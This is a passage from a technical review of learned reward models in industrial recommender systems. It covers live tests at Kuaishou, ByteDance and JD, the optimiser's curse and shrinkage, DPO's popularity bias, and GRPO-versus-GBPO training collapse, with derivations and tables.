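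The engineers also report a mild case of over-optimisation with the viewing reward. When they generated the training samples from the current policy instead of the pre-trained one, predicted viewing rose by 5.6%, but watch time rose by 0.8% and time in the app by only about 0.05%, which Kuaishou does not consider significant. They blame a poorly defined reward and call the result "slight reward hacking".

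Another side effect was lower video quality. Without filters applied afterwards, OneRec showed many more videos from viral content farms, accounts that mostly repost and re-edit other people's clips. The company noticed this problem, which its main measures had not shown, and its engineers corrected the reward by hand. When such videos exceed a set share of recommendations, OneRec multiplies their P-Scores by a factor below one. This cut their exposure by 9.59% while watch time and time in the app held steady.

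### Using the reward model at serving time

Kuaishou's main reported gains came from using the reward model differently, to choose among the generated videos before users see them. In a week-long test on 5% of traffic, the engineers compared the old recommender with OneRec alone and with OneRec plus this selection step.

| Change from the old recommender | OneRec alone | OneRec with selection |
|---|---|---|
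| Kuaishou: time in app | +0.01% | +0.54% |
| Kuaishou: likes | −2.00% | +2.43% |
| Kuaishou: comments | −1.56% | +5.27% |
| Lite: time in app | +0.06% | +1.24% |
| Lite: likes | −2.64% | +1.49% |
| Lite: comments | −2.23% | +3.20% |

Even after reinforcement learning, OneRec alone only matched the old system on time in the app. Using a learned score to select among its recommendations added about 0.5 percentage points on Kuaishou and 1.2 on Lite, compared with 0.26 and 0.22 from P-Score training in the separate test. The headline gains are therefore better evidence for selecting with a learned score than for training a policy on one. Selection is close to best-of-n sampling, so it cannot move the policy towards the reward model's errors.

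The comparison also favoured OneRec for a reason unrelated to rewards. At busy times, the old system saved computing power by showing stored recommendations, and OneRec replaced these with fresh ones. The engineers therefore added another control group in which the old system also produced fresh recommendations for every request. Against this group, OneRec's advantage in app time fell from 0.54% to 0.20% on Kuaishou and from 1.24% to 0.55% on Lite. On Lite, likes went from a gain of 1.49% to a loss of 1.71%.

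*Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) describes a system at Kuaishou's live-streaming service that uses a reward model to adjust the probabilities of item codes as the recommender generates them, without retraining. The engineers chose clicks as the objective because follows and gifts are too rare to predict reliably. Over two weeks, the click rate rose by 0.392% and live-stream watch time by 0.689%.

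### Why Kuaishou moved towards direct feedback

The engineers give two reasons for relying less on the reward model. It is susceptible to reward hacking, and generating and scoring new videos for every user would take too much computing power, so they could do this for only 1% of users. Before OneRec was widely deployed, they had little choice but to rely on the reward model, because few users had responded to OneRec's recommendations. Once OneRec served a quarter of Kuaishou's traffic, they could collect those responses directly.

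The new reward compares how long someone watched a video with how long the same person watched earlier videos of similar length. If a user watches 40 seconds of a one-minute video, and watched 40 seconds or less of 17 out of 20 comparable ones, the score is 17/20, or 0.85. Videos with scores in the top quarter of a training batch get an advantage of +1, videos the user marked as disliked get −1, and the rest get 0. Comparing videos of similar length stops long videos from getting higher scores just because they are longer.

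This reward worked much better when the training data included OneRec's own recommendations. When the engineers trained only on videos that the old system had recommended, time in the Kuaishou app rose by 0.165%, but views fell by 0.901% and comments by 4.982%. When they included OneRec's recommendations and kept the amount of data about the same, app time rose by 0.227%, views by 0.716% and comments by 6.392%. A service that has not yet deployed its new recommender has no such recommendations from it to train on.

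They then tested the reward model, direct feedback and a combination of the two. All the changes in this table are relative to the first OneRec.

| | Reward model | User feedback | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuaishou: time in app | +0.269% | +0.299% | +0.283% |
| Kuaishou: watch time | +0.537% | +0.610% | +0.118% |
| Kuaishou: likes | +6.552% | +2.435% | +7.010% |
| Kuaishou: comments | +15.472% | +0.944% | +8.763% |
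| Lite: time in app | +0.163% | +0.213% | +0.207% |
| Lite: watch time | +0.503% | +0.172% | −0.398% |
| Lite: likes | +7.798% | +4.008% | +6.267% |
| Lite: comments | +11.284% | +3.958% | +7.002% |

All three versions used a new and more efficient architecture, and the first OneRec was itself trained with a reward model. The gains in the first column therefore come mostly from the architecture, and only the differences between columns are evidence about the rewards.

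Those differences in time in the app are too small to show which method is better. User feedback beat the reward model by 0.03 percentage points on Kuaishou and 0.05 on Lite. But the user-feedback version has the same set-up as the one in the earlier test that included OneRec's recommendations, and its results differed by more than that between the two tests, going from 0.227% to 0.299% on Kuaishou and from 0.353% to 0.213% on Lite. Its effect on Kuaishou comments went from 6.392% to 0.944%, so a single figure for comments may be unreliable.

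The reward model did better than the feedback reward on likes and comments in both apps. The engineers explain that the reward model combines several user responses, while the feedback reward depends mainly on watch time. The tests therefore compare two objectives as much as they compare learned and recorded rewards. They don't show that the reward model harmed recommendations, so the case for dropping it depends more on its cost and the risk of reward hacking. They also don't establish whether watch time or likes are good measures of satisfaction.

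The version that Kuaishou deployed used only direct feedback, which the engineers say kept the system simpler. With a larger model and a longer user history, it raised time in the app by 0.467% on Kuaishou and 0.741% on Kuaishou Lite over the first OneRec. But when the new system handled every request from a separate test group, views of newly uploaded videos fell by 44.7% and 36.7%. Views of part of a catalogue can therefore fall sharply without a learned reward, although the change of architecture makes the cause hard to identify.

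### Live tests elsewhere

Other companies have published gains from learned rewards, usually from tests that changed much more than the reward. The companies ran these tests themselves, outsiders cannot repeat them, and companies have little reason to publish failed launches. The published gains are therefore probably larger than the typical result.

*OneTrans-GSR* (2026) describes one example, ByteDance's e-commerce recommender. A single policy arranges products, videos, live streams and advertisements into a complete list, and reward models score the whole list for clicks, orders and sales. Another model predicts whether a purchase will lead to a repeat purchase within 14 days. The policy can choose only from candidates supplied by earlier stages of the system, which limits how strange its lists can become. In live tests, sales per user rose by 2.63% and the repeat-purchase rate by 2.03%,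 compared with a system that generated several lists and used a second model to pick one. The new design replaced that whole system, so these gains do not show how much the reward contributed.

The ByteDance engineers also try to limit over-optimisation by scoring clicks, orders and sales with a cautious ensemble, much like those that Coste and colleagues tested on language models. Each member trains on different batches of data, and the score is the members' mean minus 0.01 standard deviations. The penalty is so small that any benefit probably comes more from averaging than from penalising disagreement. The engineers caution that their comparison with a single reward model tests complete scoring systems and does not isolate the penalty. They also do not treat the gap between offline and live gains as a direct measure of over-optimisation.

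Kuaishou's advertising service uses a learned reward less directly. *Taiji* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to predict a user's next purchase and explain the prediction. The reward combines the text's similarity to the item the user actually bought with the advertising system's estimate of the chance of a click and a purchase. The text becomes an input to the model that ranks advertisements. In a one-week test, revenue rose by 3.30% and the value delivered to advertisers by 2.83%. The test measured the whole system, including the new inputs, and the team did not separately test the learned reward on users.

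JD's *GenRec* comes closer to isolating the effect of reinforcement learning, because JD tested the recommender before and after that stage. The version trained only by imitation raised clicks by 8.5% and transactions by 7.3% over the existing system. After reinforcement learning with the gated reward, the gains were 9.5% and 8.7%. Imitation accounted for most of the improvement, and reinforcement learning added roughly one percentage point. JD reports that both versions significantly outperformed the existing system, but this does not establish that they differed significantly from each other.

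Some teams have added safeguards because they do not trust a ranking model's score by itself. The system in the *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* (2026) counts the score only if the output also passes thresholds for quality, diversity and length. In *OxygenREC-v2* (2026), another industrial team considers the design of its earlier recommender, which combined several rewards from a ranking model, prone to reward hacking. The team adds that balancing the competing rewards becomes a separate tuning problem.

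A second JD team, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reported something close to a failed live test in *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation*. They used a production ranking model's click predictions as the reward. With GRPO alone, the average click reward for the top ten recommendations rose from 0.198 to 0.216, but HR@10 fell from 11.01% to 10.39% and the share of invalid outputs rose from 0.08% to 0.89%. Adding a fixed amount of imitation, much as OneRec does, restored HR@10 to 11.06% and raised the click reward to 0.239.

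This mixture raised the learned reward by 21% offline with no loss of accuracy. In a two-week live test, however, it produced no statistically significant change in page views (+0.09%), click rate (−0.09%) or time spent (+0.01%).

Xu and colleagues then restricted when the reward could influence training. Their method applies GRPO only if the item the user chose next falls outside the top third of the policy's ranking, so that the policy has something to learn. The reward model must also rank that item in its top third and place five products generated for other users near the bottom. Otherwise, the policy learns by imitation alone. The resulting policy had a slightly lower click reward than the fixed mixture, but its live gains were significant, at 0.43% for page views, 0.27% for the click rate and 0.23% for time spent.

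The two tests ran in different weeks of March against different control groups, so they do not prove that the restricted method was better. They still support the third position's reliance on live tests, because the offline figures did not indicate how little the fixed mixture would help. A live test can rule out a policy like this one, but it does not fix the reward. Xu and colleagues trained on a single week of data partly because standard GRPO on a larger set had led to reward hacking and a sharp fall in HR@10, which they had not yet found a robust way to prevent.

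## Can a reward model judge items a user has never met?

Live tests catch a bad policy only after engineers have trained it. The three positions differ earlier, on whether a reward model's scores for unfamiliar items deserve any trust. Even when the average error on held-out ratings is small, the reward can still be unsafe to maximise, because training moves the policy towards the items with the highest predictions, which may be high because the items are good or because the model overrates them.

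### How selection produces overestimates

*Calibration Matters* (Fan, Si and Zhang, 2022) gives an example with two adverts. Both have a true click rate of 0.5, and for each one the model predicts 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability, so its predictions are right on average. The system then shows the advert with the higher prediction. At least one of the two predictions is 0.6 in three cases out of four, so the average prediction for the advert shown is 0.75 · 0.6 + 0.25 · 0.4 = 0.55, although its true click rate is 0.5.

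The same thing happens with n items of equal true value, if the model's errors are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. The chance that all n errors lie below x is Φ(x/σ)ⁿ, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Differentiating this gives the density of the largest error, and the average of the largest error is

σ · ∫ z · n · φ(z) · Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz

where φ is the standard normal density. The last column of the table gives the average overestimate in stars for the best-looking item.

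| Items | Value of the integral | Overestimate at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 |
| 695,762 (Amazon Books) | 4.79 | 2.40 |

The overestimate grows slowly with n and is on average at most σ√(2 log n). Let M be the largest error. For any positive t, exp(t · E[M]) is at most E[exp(tM)], which is at most the sum of the averages of exp(t · error) for the n errors, n · exp(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[M] ≤ (log n)/t + tσ²/2. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 log n)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 log n).

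This is the optimiser's curse that Jeunen and Goethals tried to counter with pessimism. Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) presents it as a problem for any decision based on imperfect estimates, not only competitive bidding.

A policy with a KL penalty spreads its probability over many items, so the reward model overestimates its recommendations less than those of a policy that always picks the top-scoring item. Suppose the catalogue is large and the reference policy gives every item the same probability. The weights exp(error/β) then raise the average error of the recommended items from 0 to σ²/β, at a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²). Eliminating β gives an average overestimate of σ√(2 · KL), which grows with the square root of the KL divergence, the distance Gao and colleagues used in their curves for language models. With σ and β both at 0.5, the overestimate is half a star at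 a KL of 0.5.

### How far to shrink an estimate

When all items are equally good, choosing the wrong one costs nothing. Now let the true values t vary, with a normal distribution of mean μ and standard deviation τ, and let the prediction x be t plus an error. For a given x, the probability of each t is proportional to

exp( −(t − μ)²/(2τ²) − (x − t)²/(2σ²) )

The exponent is quadratic in t, so this is another normal distribution, and its mean is where the exponent peaks. Setting the derivative to zero gives (t − μ)/τ² = (x − t)/σ², and solving for t gives

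best estimate = μ + k · (x − μ), with k = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

If τ and σ are both 0.5, then k is 0.5, and an item with a prediction of 5 stars in a catalogue that averages 3 has an expected true rating of 4. Among 1,000 such items, the one with the highest prediction has a prediction 2.29 stars above the average and a true value 1.15 above it. If τ is 1, the overestimate falls from 1.15 stars to 0.72, because real differences account for more of the spread in predictions. After correcting an error in their original simulation, Smith and Winkler (2007) also found that disappointment decreases as the true values move further apart.

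The optimiser's curse therefore does less harm here than the overestimates suggest. The model predicts an improvement of 2.29 stars and the actual improvement is half that, but the recommended item is still much better than an average one, and a larger catalogue makes it better still. Shrinking every prediction by the same factor k does not change the order of the items. In the penalised objective, a k of 0.5 is equivalent to doubling β.

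### Unequal and shared errors

Quality can fall when the model's errors are larger for some items than for others. Suppose there are 100 familiar items and 900 obscure ones, and the true ratings in both groups average 3 stars with a standard deviation of 0.3. The model has plenty of feedback on the familiar items but little on the obscure ones.

| | Familiar | Obscure |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the error | 0.1 | 0.5 |
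| k | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Average prediction for the best-looking item | 3.79 | 4.87 |
| Average true rating of that item | 3.71 | 3.50 |

A recommender that chooses only among the familiar items gets a true rating of 3.71. If it searches the whole catalogue, it nearly always picks an obscure item, so the learned reward rises by more than a star and the true rating falls to 3.50. This is over-optimisation, even though the model's errors average zero for both familiar and obscure items.

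Shrinking each prediction by its own k fixes the problem, because the best familiar item then ranks above the best obscure one. Pessimistic rules also lower uncertain predictions the most. *Pessimistic Off-Policy Optimization for Learning to Rank* (2022) extends these rules from single recommendations to ranked lists. Both methods require an estimate of how uncertain each prediction is.

Correlation between errors can reduce the overestimate. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the shared part shifts all the predictions equally and doesn't affect the choice, so the overestimate is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.75, the overestimate for 1,000 items falls from 1.62 to 0.81. If the 1,000 items instead form ten groups of close substitutes and the error is identical within each group, there are only ten independent errors, and the overestimate is 0.77. But the policy may then fill a user's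 whole list from one overrated group.

The model's errors can also be the same across users. If it overrates the same book for everyone, the policy recommends that book to everyone, which contributes to exposure collapse. Overrating different books for different users would scatter the mistakes over the catalogue, even if the overestimate for each user were just as large.

### Reward-model error beside simple averages

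Chidambaram and colleagues compared their reward models with three predictors that need no training: the user's average past rating, the item's average past rating, and the average of all ratings. Lower figures are better.

| Dataset | Error | User mean | Item mean | Global mean | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | Squared | 1.078 | 0.918 | 1.239 | 1.217 |
| | Absolute | 0.823 | 0.762 | 0.927 | 0.868 |
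| MovieLens 20M | Squared | 0.955 | 0.890 | 1.094 | 0.896 |
| | Absolute | 0.759 | 0.732 | 0.842 | 0.731 |
| Amazon Books | Squared | 1.158 | 0.729 | 1.187 | 1.107 |
| | Absolute | 0.741 | 0.565 | 0.864 | 0.814 |
| Netflix | Squared | 2.412 | 2.568 | 2.568 | 2.486 |
| | Absolute | 2.112 | 2.442 | 2.451 | 1.916 |

On Amazon Books, the reward model's squared error was 52% higher than that of predicting each item's mean. On MovieLens 1M, its squared error was less than 2% lower than that of predicting the same constant for every user and film. A policy trained on such a model gets little reliable information from it and can exploit its errors across a large catalogue.

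The model did best on Netflix, where its absolute error was about a fifth lower than the item mean's. The paper's text understates this result by describing it as comparable to the item mean. It also reports that the model had the lowest squared error on Netflix, but the table shows that it had the lowest absolute error.

The comparison is strong evidence against these reward models but weaker evidence against learned rewards in general, because each model was a shallow output layer on a recommender whose representations came only from behaviour. The item mean is a simple learned predictor, so its lower error shows that the Amazon data support a better model than the one the researchers trained. An obvious improvement would be to give the model each book's average rating as an input.

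The size of the gap on Amazon Books is also uncertain. The paper calls the averages historical but does not specify which ratings they include. If a book's average included the rating to be predicted, the item mean would look more accurate than it is, especially for books with few ratings. For a book with two ratings, including that rating would cut the squared error to a quarter of its correct value.

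Average error also does not reliably show how much damage a reward model can do. The user mean has the lowest squared error on Netflix, but it gives every title the same score for a given user, so it cannot rank them. A model that predicts one star too many for every title a harsh critic watches has a squared error of 1 for that user but can still rank the titles perfectly. The reward model's error may therefore include mistakes that do no harm. Its errors may be much worse on items that users did not choose, which the table does not cover.

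### A scorer that does distinguish between users

Collaborative-filtering scores do better when the task is to rank the whole catalogue for each user. Li and colleagues had their SASRec model do this for each test user, without any policy in between. On Amazon Beauty, the user's next item was in the top ten in 6.95% of cases, compared with 1.30% when everyone got the same list, ranked by each item's average SASRec score. On Sports and Outdoors, the figures were 3.81% and 1.93%.

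On Beauty, this means about 1,095 hits among 15,750 users instead of about 205. An item's general appeal cannot explain the difference, and the model was not trained on these test items, so it must have learned something about which items suit which users.

This result does not contradict the Amazon Books comparison, because predicting what a user will choose may be easier than predicting how much the user will like it.

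The result also doesn't show that SASRec's highest scores are safe to maximise. In 93% of cases on Beauty, the item the user chose next was not among its ten highest-scoring items. Some of those high-scoring items may have been excellent recommendations and others serious overestimates, but we can't tell which from the hit rate.

SASRec was also less accurate than the policies it was supposed to improve. If the policy that used semantic IDs had learned to reproduce SASRec's ranking exactly, its HR@10 would have fallen by almost a fifth on both datasets. A less accurate scorer can still help if it captures information the policy lacks, but that is a reason to combine the two, for example with a KL penalty, rather than maximise the score alone.

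### Maximisation bias in advertising

Advertising companies have a financial reason to measure the optimiser's curse. They bid for space according to the predicted click rate, so an overestimate can lead them to overcharge clients. Fan and colleagues call the effect maximisation bias. They measured it on 15 million records from the advertising company Criteo, using a recommendation model released by Meta.

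The model predicted the click probability for each test record, and the researchers compared predicted with actual clicks among the records with the highest predictions. Across 40 repetitions, the model overestimated clicks by an average of 3.2% in the top 2% of records and 3.9% in the top 10%. Four standard calibration methods, which adjust predictions to fit held-out data, still left overestimates of 1.6% to 2.3%.

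Their own correction uses the shrinkage factor k. The predictions have variance τ² + σ² across adverts, and k equals 1 minus the share of this variance that is error. To estimate the error, they retrain the model with a different random seed and measure how much the two versions disagree. They then shrink each prediction towards the average on the log-odds scale. This left an underestimate of about 0.5% in both groups, roughly one standard error from zero. The method doubles the computation needed for training but adds none when serving adverts.

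The correction makes the bids more accurate without changing which adverts the system ranks highest. It would therefore not solve the problem with the obscure items, which requires a separate factor for each item. Like an ensemble, it also misses any errors that the two versions share.

The overestimates of 3% to 4% probably understate the problem for a policy that searches a whole catalogue, because Criteo's records contain only adverts that people saw. The researchers removed each record with a probability equal to its predicted click rate, to imitate the weaker adverts in a full set of candidates. This reduced the share of clicks from 25.3% to 20.1% and made the test harder, but it added no data on adverts that nobody saw.

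Live tests have the same bias. When engineers try several versions and launch the one with the best result, they tend to overestimate its benefit. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) apply shrinkage to this problem in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*.

### Does accuracy predict the quality of the policy?

If a reward model's accuracy predicted the quality of the policy trained on it, engineers could reject bad reward models before training a policy. The most direct evidence comes from language models. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, researchers trained ten reward models on preference data with different shares of the labels reversed. Each model in turn served as the gold standard for the other nine. The rank correlation between a model's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO.

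These correlations are high enough to make accuracy useful for screening out bad reward models, but it does not separate models that score about the same. Calibration error, which measures how far predicted probabilities are from observed frequencies, was almost useless, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.06.

The same paper derives a measure of over-optimisation, k, by assuming that the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed. Under that assumption, a reward model that ranks 75% of pairs correctly has a k of 0.5, so half of the advantage it predicts for an item is error. Some of the real models did not follow the predicted curve, which suggests that their errors were not simply independent noise.

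For PPO, the reward model's accuracy predicted policy quality best when the test pairs compared highly ranked answers with middling ones. For best-of-n, pairs of middling and poor answers worked better. The researchers explain that PPO optimises more aggressively and pushes the policy towards highly ranked answers, so the reward model's accuracy matters most on those answers.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* that scores on existing reward-model benchmarks correlate only weakly with the performance of optimised policies. They recommend many comparisons per question, with answers from a variety of models. They also warn against designing a benchmark solely to predict over-optimisation, because the benchmarks that predicted it best were worse at predicting some kinds of downstream performance.

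Scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025) strongly predict how well a reward model works in best-of-n sampling. In reinforcement learning, performance also depends on whether the reward model and the policy come from the same model family. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) study preferences that differ between users in *Personalized RewardBench*, which is closer to recommendation. They claim that its scores correlate significantly better with policy quality than those of other benchmarks, for both best-of-n and PPO, but their policies write text and do not choose from a catalogue.

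Li and colleagues ran a small comparison using four recommender scorers: SASRec, the recurrent network GRU4Rec, a two-tower model and a model that predicts each user's response to one item at a time. For each scorer, this table shows the HR@10 when it ranks the catalogue directly and the HR@10 of a semantic-ID policy trained on its raw scores.

| Scorer | Beauty: scorer | Beauty: policy | Sports: scorer | Sports: policy |
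|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | 0.0695 | 0.0843 | 0.0381 | 0.0418 |
| Two-tower | 0.0670 | 0.0769 | 0.0401 | 0.0475 |
| GRU4Rec | 0.0613 | 0.0864 | 0.0321 | 0.0434 |
| One item at a time | 0.0370 | 0.0702 | 0.0243 | 0.0352 |

The least accurate scorer produced the least accurate policy on both datasets. Among the other three, more accurate scorers did not reliably produce better policies. GRU4Rec was the least accurate of the three on Beauty but produced the best policy, and on Sports it produced a better policy than the more accurate SASRec. Four scorers are too few for a reliable correlation, but the pattern resembles that in language models, where accuracy helps identify bad reward models but is less useful for choosing among reasonable ones.

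### Measuring error where the policy goes

Neither Chidambaram and colleagues nor Li and colleagues measured their reward models' errors on the items their trained policies recommended. To test this directly, researchers could train a policy against a reward model, then show users some items drawn at random from the catalogue and some that the policy picked. They would record the reward model's predicted rating for each item before the user saw it, then subtract the user's actual rating. A third set of items, picked by the reference policy, would show whether training had improved the recommendations.

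The test would require only about 400 independent ratings per set to measure the average overestimate to within 0.1 stars, if individual errors have a standard deviation of one star. Researchers would need ratings from nearly everyone who was shown an item, because people who volunteer a rating may like the item more than those who don't. Collecting these ratings would be easy for short videos but much harder for books.

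If the reward model predicted users' ratings of the random items no better than each item's average rating did, it could not judge unfamiliar items for individual users, and Chidambaram and colleagues would be right to avoid it. If it did well on the random items but greatly overestimated the policy's picks, selection would be the main problem, and shrinkage, pessimism or a larger β might fix it. Even with a large overestimate, the learned reward would be worth using if users rated the policy's picks higher than those of the reference policy.

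## Is the fault in the reward or in the optimiser?

An engineer whose reward model has moderate errors can keep it and change the training method if the damage comes from PPO, GRPO or DPO. If the reward model is the cause, a gentler method will only delay the decline. Chidambaram and colleagues expect the reward model's errors to lead to this decline under any optimiser. DPO is a useful place to start because it can go wrong without a reward model.

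### How DPO can lower the item it prefers

DPO's loss depends only on the margin, which is the implied reward of the chosen item minus that of the rejected one. The margin can grow while both items become less likely, as long as the rejected item's probability falls by a larger factor.

This can happen because recommenders compute all their scores from shared parameters. A DPO step meant to raise the chosen item's score and lower the rejected item's therefore changes the other items' scores too. It could not happen if the policy had a separate, adjustable score for every item, because the step would then change only those two scores.

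Suppose the policy describes the user and each film by two numbers. To get a film's score, it multiplies the user's numbers by the film's and adds the results, and a film's probability is proportional to exp(score). The thriller's numbers are (2, 0), the documentary's (1, 1) and the comedy's (−1, 1). DPO trains on one pair, which correctly prefers the documentary to the thriller, and adjusts only the user's numbers. Each step moves them in the direction of the documentary minus the thriller, which is (−1, 1). For every unit of movement, the thriller's score falls by 2, the documentary's stays the same and the comedy's rises by 2. At β = 1, this gives:

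| Margin | Loss | Thriller (rejected) | Documentary (chosen) | Comedy (in no pair) | True rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 2.70 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 2.85 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.037 | 0.163 | 0.801 | 2.73 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.027 | 0.972 | 2.54 |

The loss improves in every row, but the true rating rises and then falls below its starting value, even though the only label in the data was correct.

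When both items in each pair come from the reference policy π₀, some fall in their average log-probability is unavoidable. The average of log(π/π₀) over items drawn from π₀ equals −KL(π₀ ‖ π), which is negative whenever the two policies differ, so the implied rewards of the training items must average less than zero. Chosen items can still become more likely, but only if the log-probability of the rejected items falls by more. A drop in the average is therefore not a sign of failure, and engineers have to track the chosen items separately.

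When Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained language models with DPO, the models' quality often began to fall before the end of the first pass through the data.

### Pairs that favour popular items

Recommender teams often pair the item a user chose with one drawn at random. This creates a bias that we can calculate. For a given history, let p(a) be the share of users who chose item a, and n(a) the probability of drawing it as the rejected item. In a pair made of a and b, the odds that a is the chosen one are p(a)n(b) to p(b)n(a). Under the Bradley–Terry model, the logarithm of these odds is the difference between the two rewards, so the implied reward that fits the data best is log[p(a)/n(a)] plus a constant. Setting this equal to β · log[π(a)/π₀(a)] gives the policy that DPO moves towards:

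π(a) ∝ π₀(a) · [p(a)/n(a)]^(1/β)

Imitation has already made π₀ roughly equal to p. If the rejected items are drawn uniformly, the result is proportional to p^(1 + 1/β), which counts popularity twice or more. In the three-film example, the thriller's probability rises from 0.50 to 0.66 at β = 1 and to 0.996 at β = 0.1. If the rejected items come from π₀ instead, the ratio p/n is about 1 and the policy barely changes. Real runs move towards this limit but stop long before reaching it.

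In *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) sorted items into five groups by popularity and counted how often a language-model recommender suggested each group. After DPO, the recommender suggested the most popular groups more often and the least popular ones less often.

Zhao and colleagues treat popularity as one case of a wider problem, in which temporary circumstances shape the training data. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, for example, demand for medical, fitness and entertainment products rose together, so a model might learn that people who buy fitness equipment also want medical supplies. They argue that if a feature of the circumstances is more common among preferred items than rejected ones, DPO gives it more and more weight. Their bound on the resulting error is proportional to the product of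 that weight and the difference in circumstances between training and use.

Their remedy groups training examples by inferred circumstances and penalises the policy for behaving differently across the groups. They report an average improvement of 17.17% across four measures and four kinds of data shift. The bias originates in the pairs, so a different optimiser would not remove it, but DPO with a small β magnifies it.

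The formula above also applies to S-DPO. Tan and colleagues found that S-DPO's margin was a poor guide to accuracy. They used three rejected items for each chosen one, a β of 0.1 and one pass through the data. On both Toys and Yelp, S-DPO's final NDCG@10 was about 6% below that of D³.

*Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models*, by researchers from the University of Science and Technology of China and Kuaishou, reports S-DPO runs that started from an imitation-trained version of TIGER, a recommender that generates item codes. The researchers counted a run as collapsed, and stopped it, when validation HR@10 fell more than 0.02 below its previous best. They ran S-DPO once on each of three Amazon categories, and all three runs collapsed. The best checkpoints before the collapse had an HR@10 of 0.0694 on Beauty (0.0682 for imitation alone), 0.0559 on Toys (0.0583)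 and 0.0367 on Sports (0.0391). Errors in a reward model cannot explain these collapses, because the preference pairs used items that users had chosen.

### Updates without a limit

The same researchers trace many failures of GRPO to the size of its updates. Let π be an item's current probability and ρ the ratio of π to its probability under the policy that proposed it. Before averaging, an item with advantage A gets a push on its own score of

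A · ρ · (1 − π)

Clipping removes this push for a well-scored item once ρ exceeds 1 + ε, and for a poorly scored item once ρ is below 1 − ε, so the policy learns nothing more from those samples. But clipping does not limit the push when a poorly scored item has a large ρ. ρ can become large when updates for other users make the item more likely after the policy has proposed it, and a few such items can then dominate training.

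The proposed alternative, gradient-bounded policy optimisation (GBPO), maximises A · π/D, where A is the item's advantage, π is its current probability, and training treats D as a constant. When A is positive, D is the larger of π and the item's earlier probability. When A is negative, D is the larger of 1 − π and the earlier probability. The push becomes A · π(1 − π)/D, so its size is at most A · (1 − π) when A is positive and |A| · π when A is negative.

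This table compares the two methods for a single-token item, with ε = 0.2 and an advantage of +1 or −1.

| Item | Earlier probability | Current probability | GRPO push | GBPO push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well scored, now twice as likely | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Poorly scored, now much likelier | 0.001 | 0.05 | 47.5 | 0.05 |
| Poorly scored, slightly less likely | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.86 | 0.045 |

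For codes with several parts, GBPO uses the geometric mean of the parts' probabilities. The update is still capped, but it shrinks more slowly as a poorly scored item becomes unlikely.

The researchers compared GBPO with GRPO and four related methods. For each user history, the policy generated 32 items, and the five that DIN ranked highest got a reward of 1. Every run also included a small imitation loss. With TIGER, on the three Amazon categories and a dataset of Steam game reviews, all 60 runs of the other methods collapsed, while none of the 12 GBPO runs did.

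GBPO's advantage in accuracy was less consistent than its advantage in stability. On the Amazon categories with TIGER, GBPO had the highest average HR@10, and 28 of 60 comparisons with the other methods were statistically significant. None of the comparisons on Steam was significant. With HSTU instead of TIGER, Dual-Clip PPO had a higher average HR@10 than GBPO on all three categories, although seven of its nine runs recorded infinite or undefined losses. Dual-Clip PPO also limits updates on poorly scored items, by ignoring them once ρ passes a threshold.

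The evidence that large negative updates cause collapse is fairly good. Spikes in their size coincided with the falls in accuracy. Another method, GPPO, collapsed within the first epoch until the researchers scaled its negative updates down to a hundredth. The collapses were also sudden. In 75 of 88 cases across TIGER and HSTU, HR@10 fell by more than 0.02 in a single epoch. A policy slowly learning to exploit a reward model would probably decline more gradually. However, the training plots do not include the reward, so it is unclear whether it was still rising when accuracy fell.

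The training set-up also makes large updates more likely, because the researchers refreshed the proposing policy only once per epoch, which gave probabilities time to drift. If a policy proposes new items before every update, ρ equals 1 and neither problem arises. GBPO may therefore help much less in systems that refresh their candidates often.

### Changing the reward and the optimiser

*Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* also includes runs that replaced the top-five reward with DIN's raw scores. Combining these with the main results separates the effect of the reward from that of the optimiser. The figures are NDCG@10 for TIGER. The GRPO figures come from the best checkpoint before collapse, and the raw-score figures come from single runs.

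| Training | Beauty | Toys | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.0374 | 0.0300 | 0.0197 |
| GRPO, raw scores | 0.0334 | 0.0265 | 0.0192 |
| GBPO, raw scores | 0.0333 | 0.0346 | 0.0237 |
| GRPO, top five | 0.0397 | 0.0319 | 0.0217 |
| GBPO, top five | 0.0412 | 0.0426 | 0.0245 |

On Beauty, the reward mattered more than the optimiser. Switching from GRPO to GBPO made no difference with raw scores, and both policies ended 11% below imitation. Switching to the top-five reward raised NDCG@10 by 19% with GRPO and 24% with GBPO. On Toys, the optimiser mattered more, since GBPO beat GRPO by about a third with raw scores and again with the top-five reward. On Sports, the two changes had more similar effects.

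The raw scores on Beauty show that a stable optimiser does not make every reward safe. The GBPO run never collapsed, but the trained policy still ranked items less accurately than the starting policy. The researchers acknowledge that a flawed reward can still lead to reward hacking with GBPO.

GRPO with the top-five reward improved on imitation in all three categories before it collapsed. An engineer who stopped training early would have gained from a learned reward even with an unstable optimiser.

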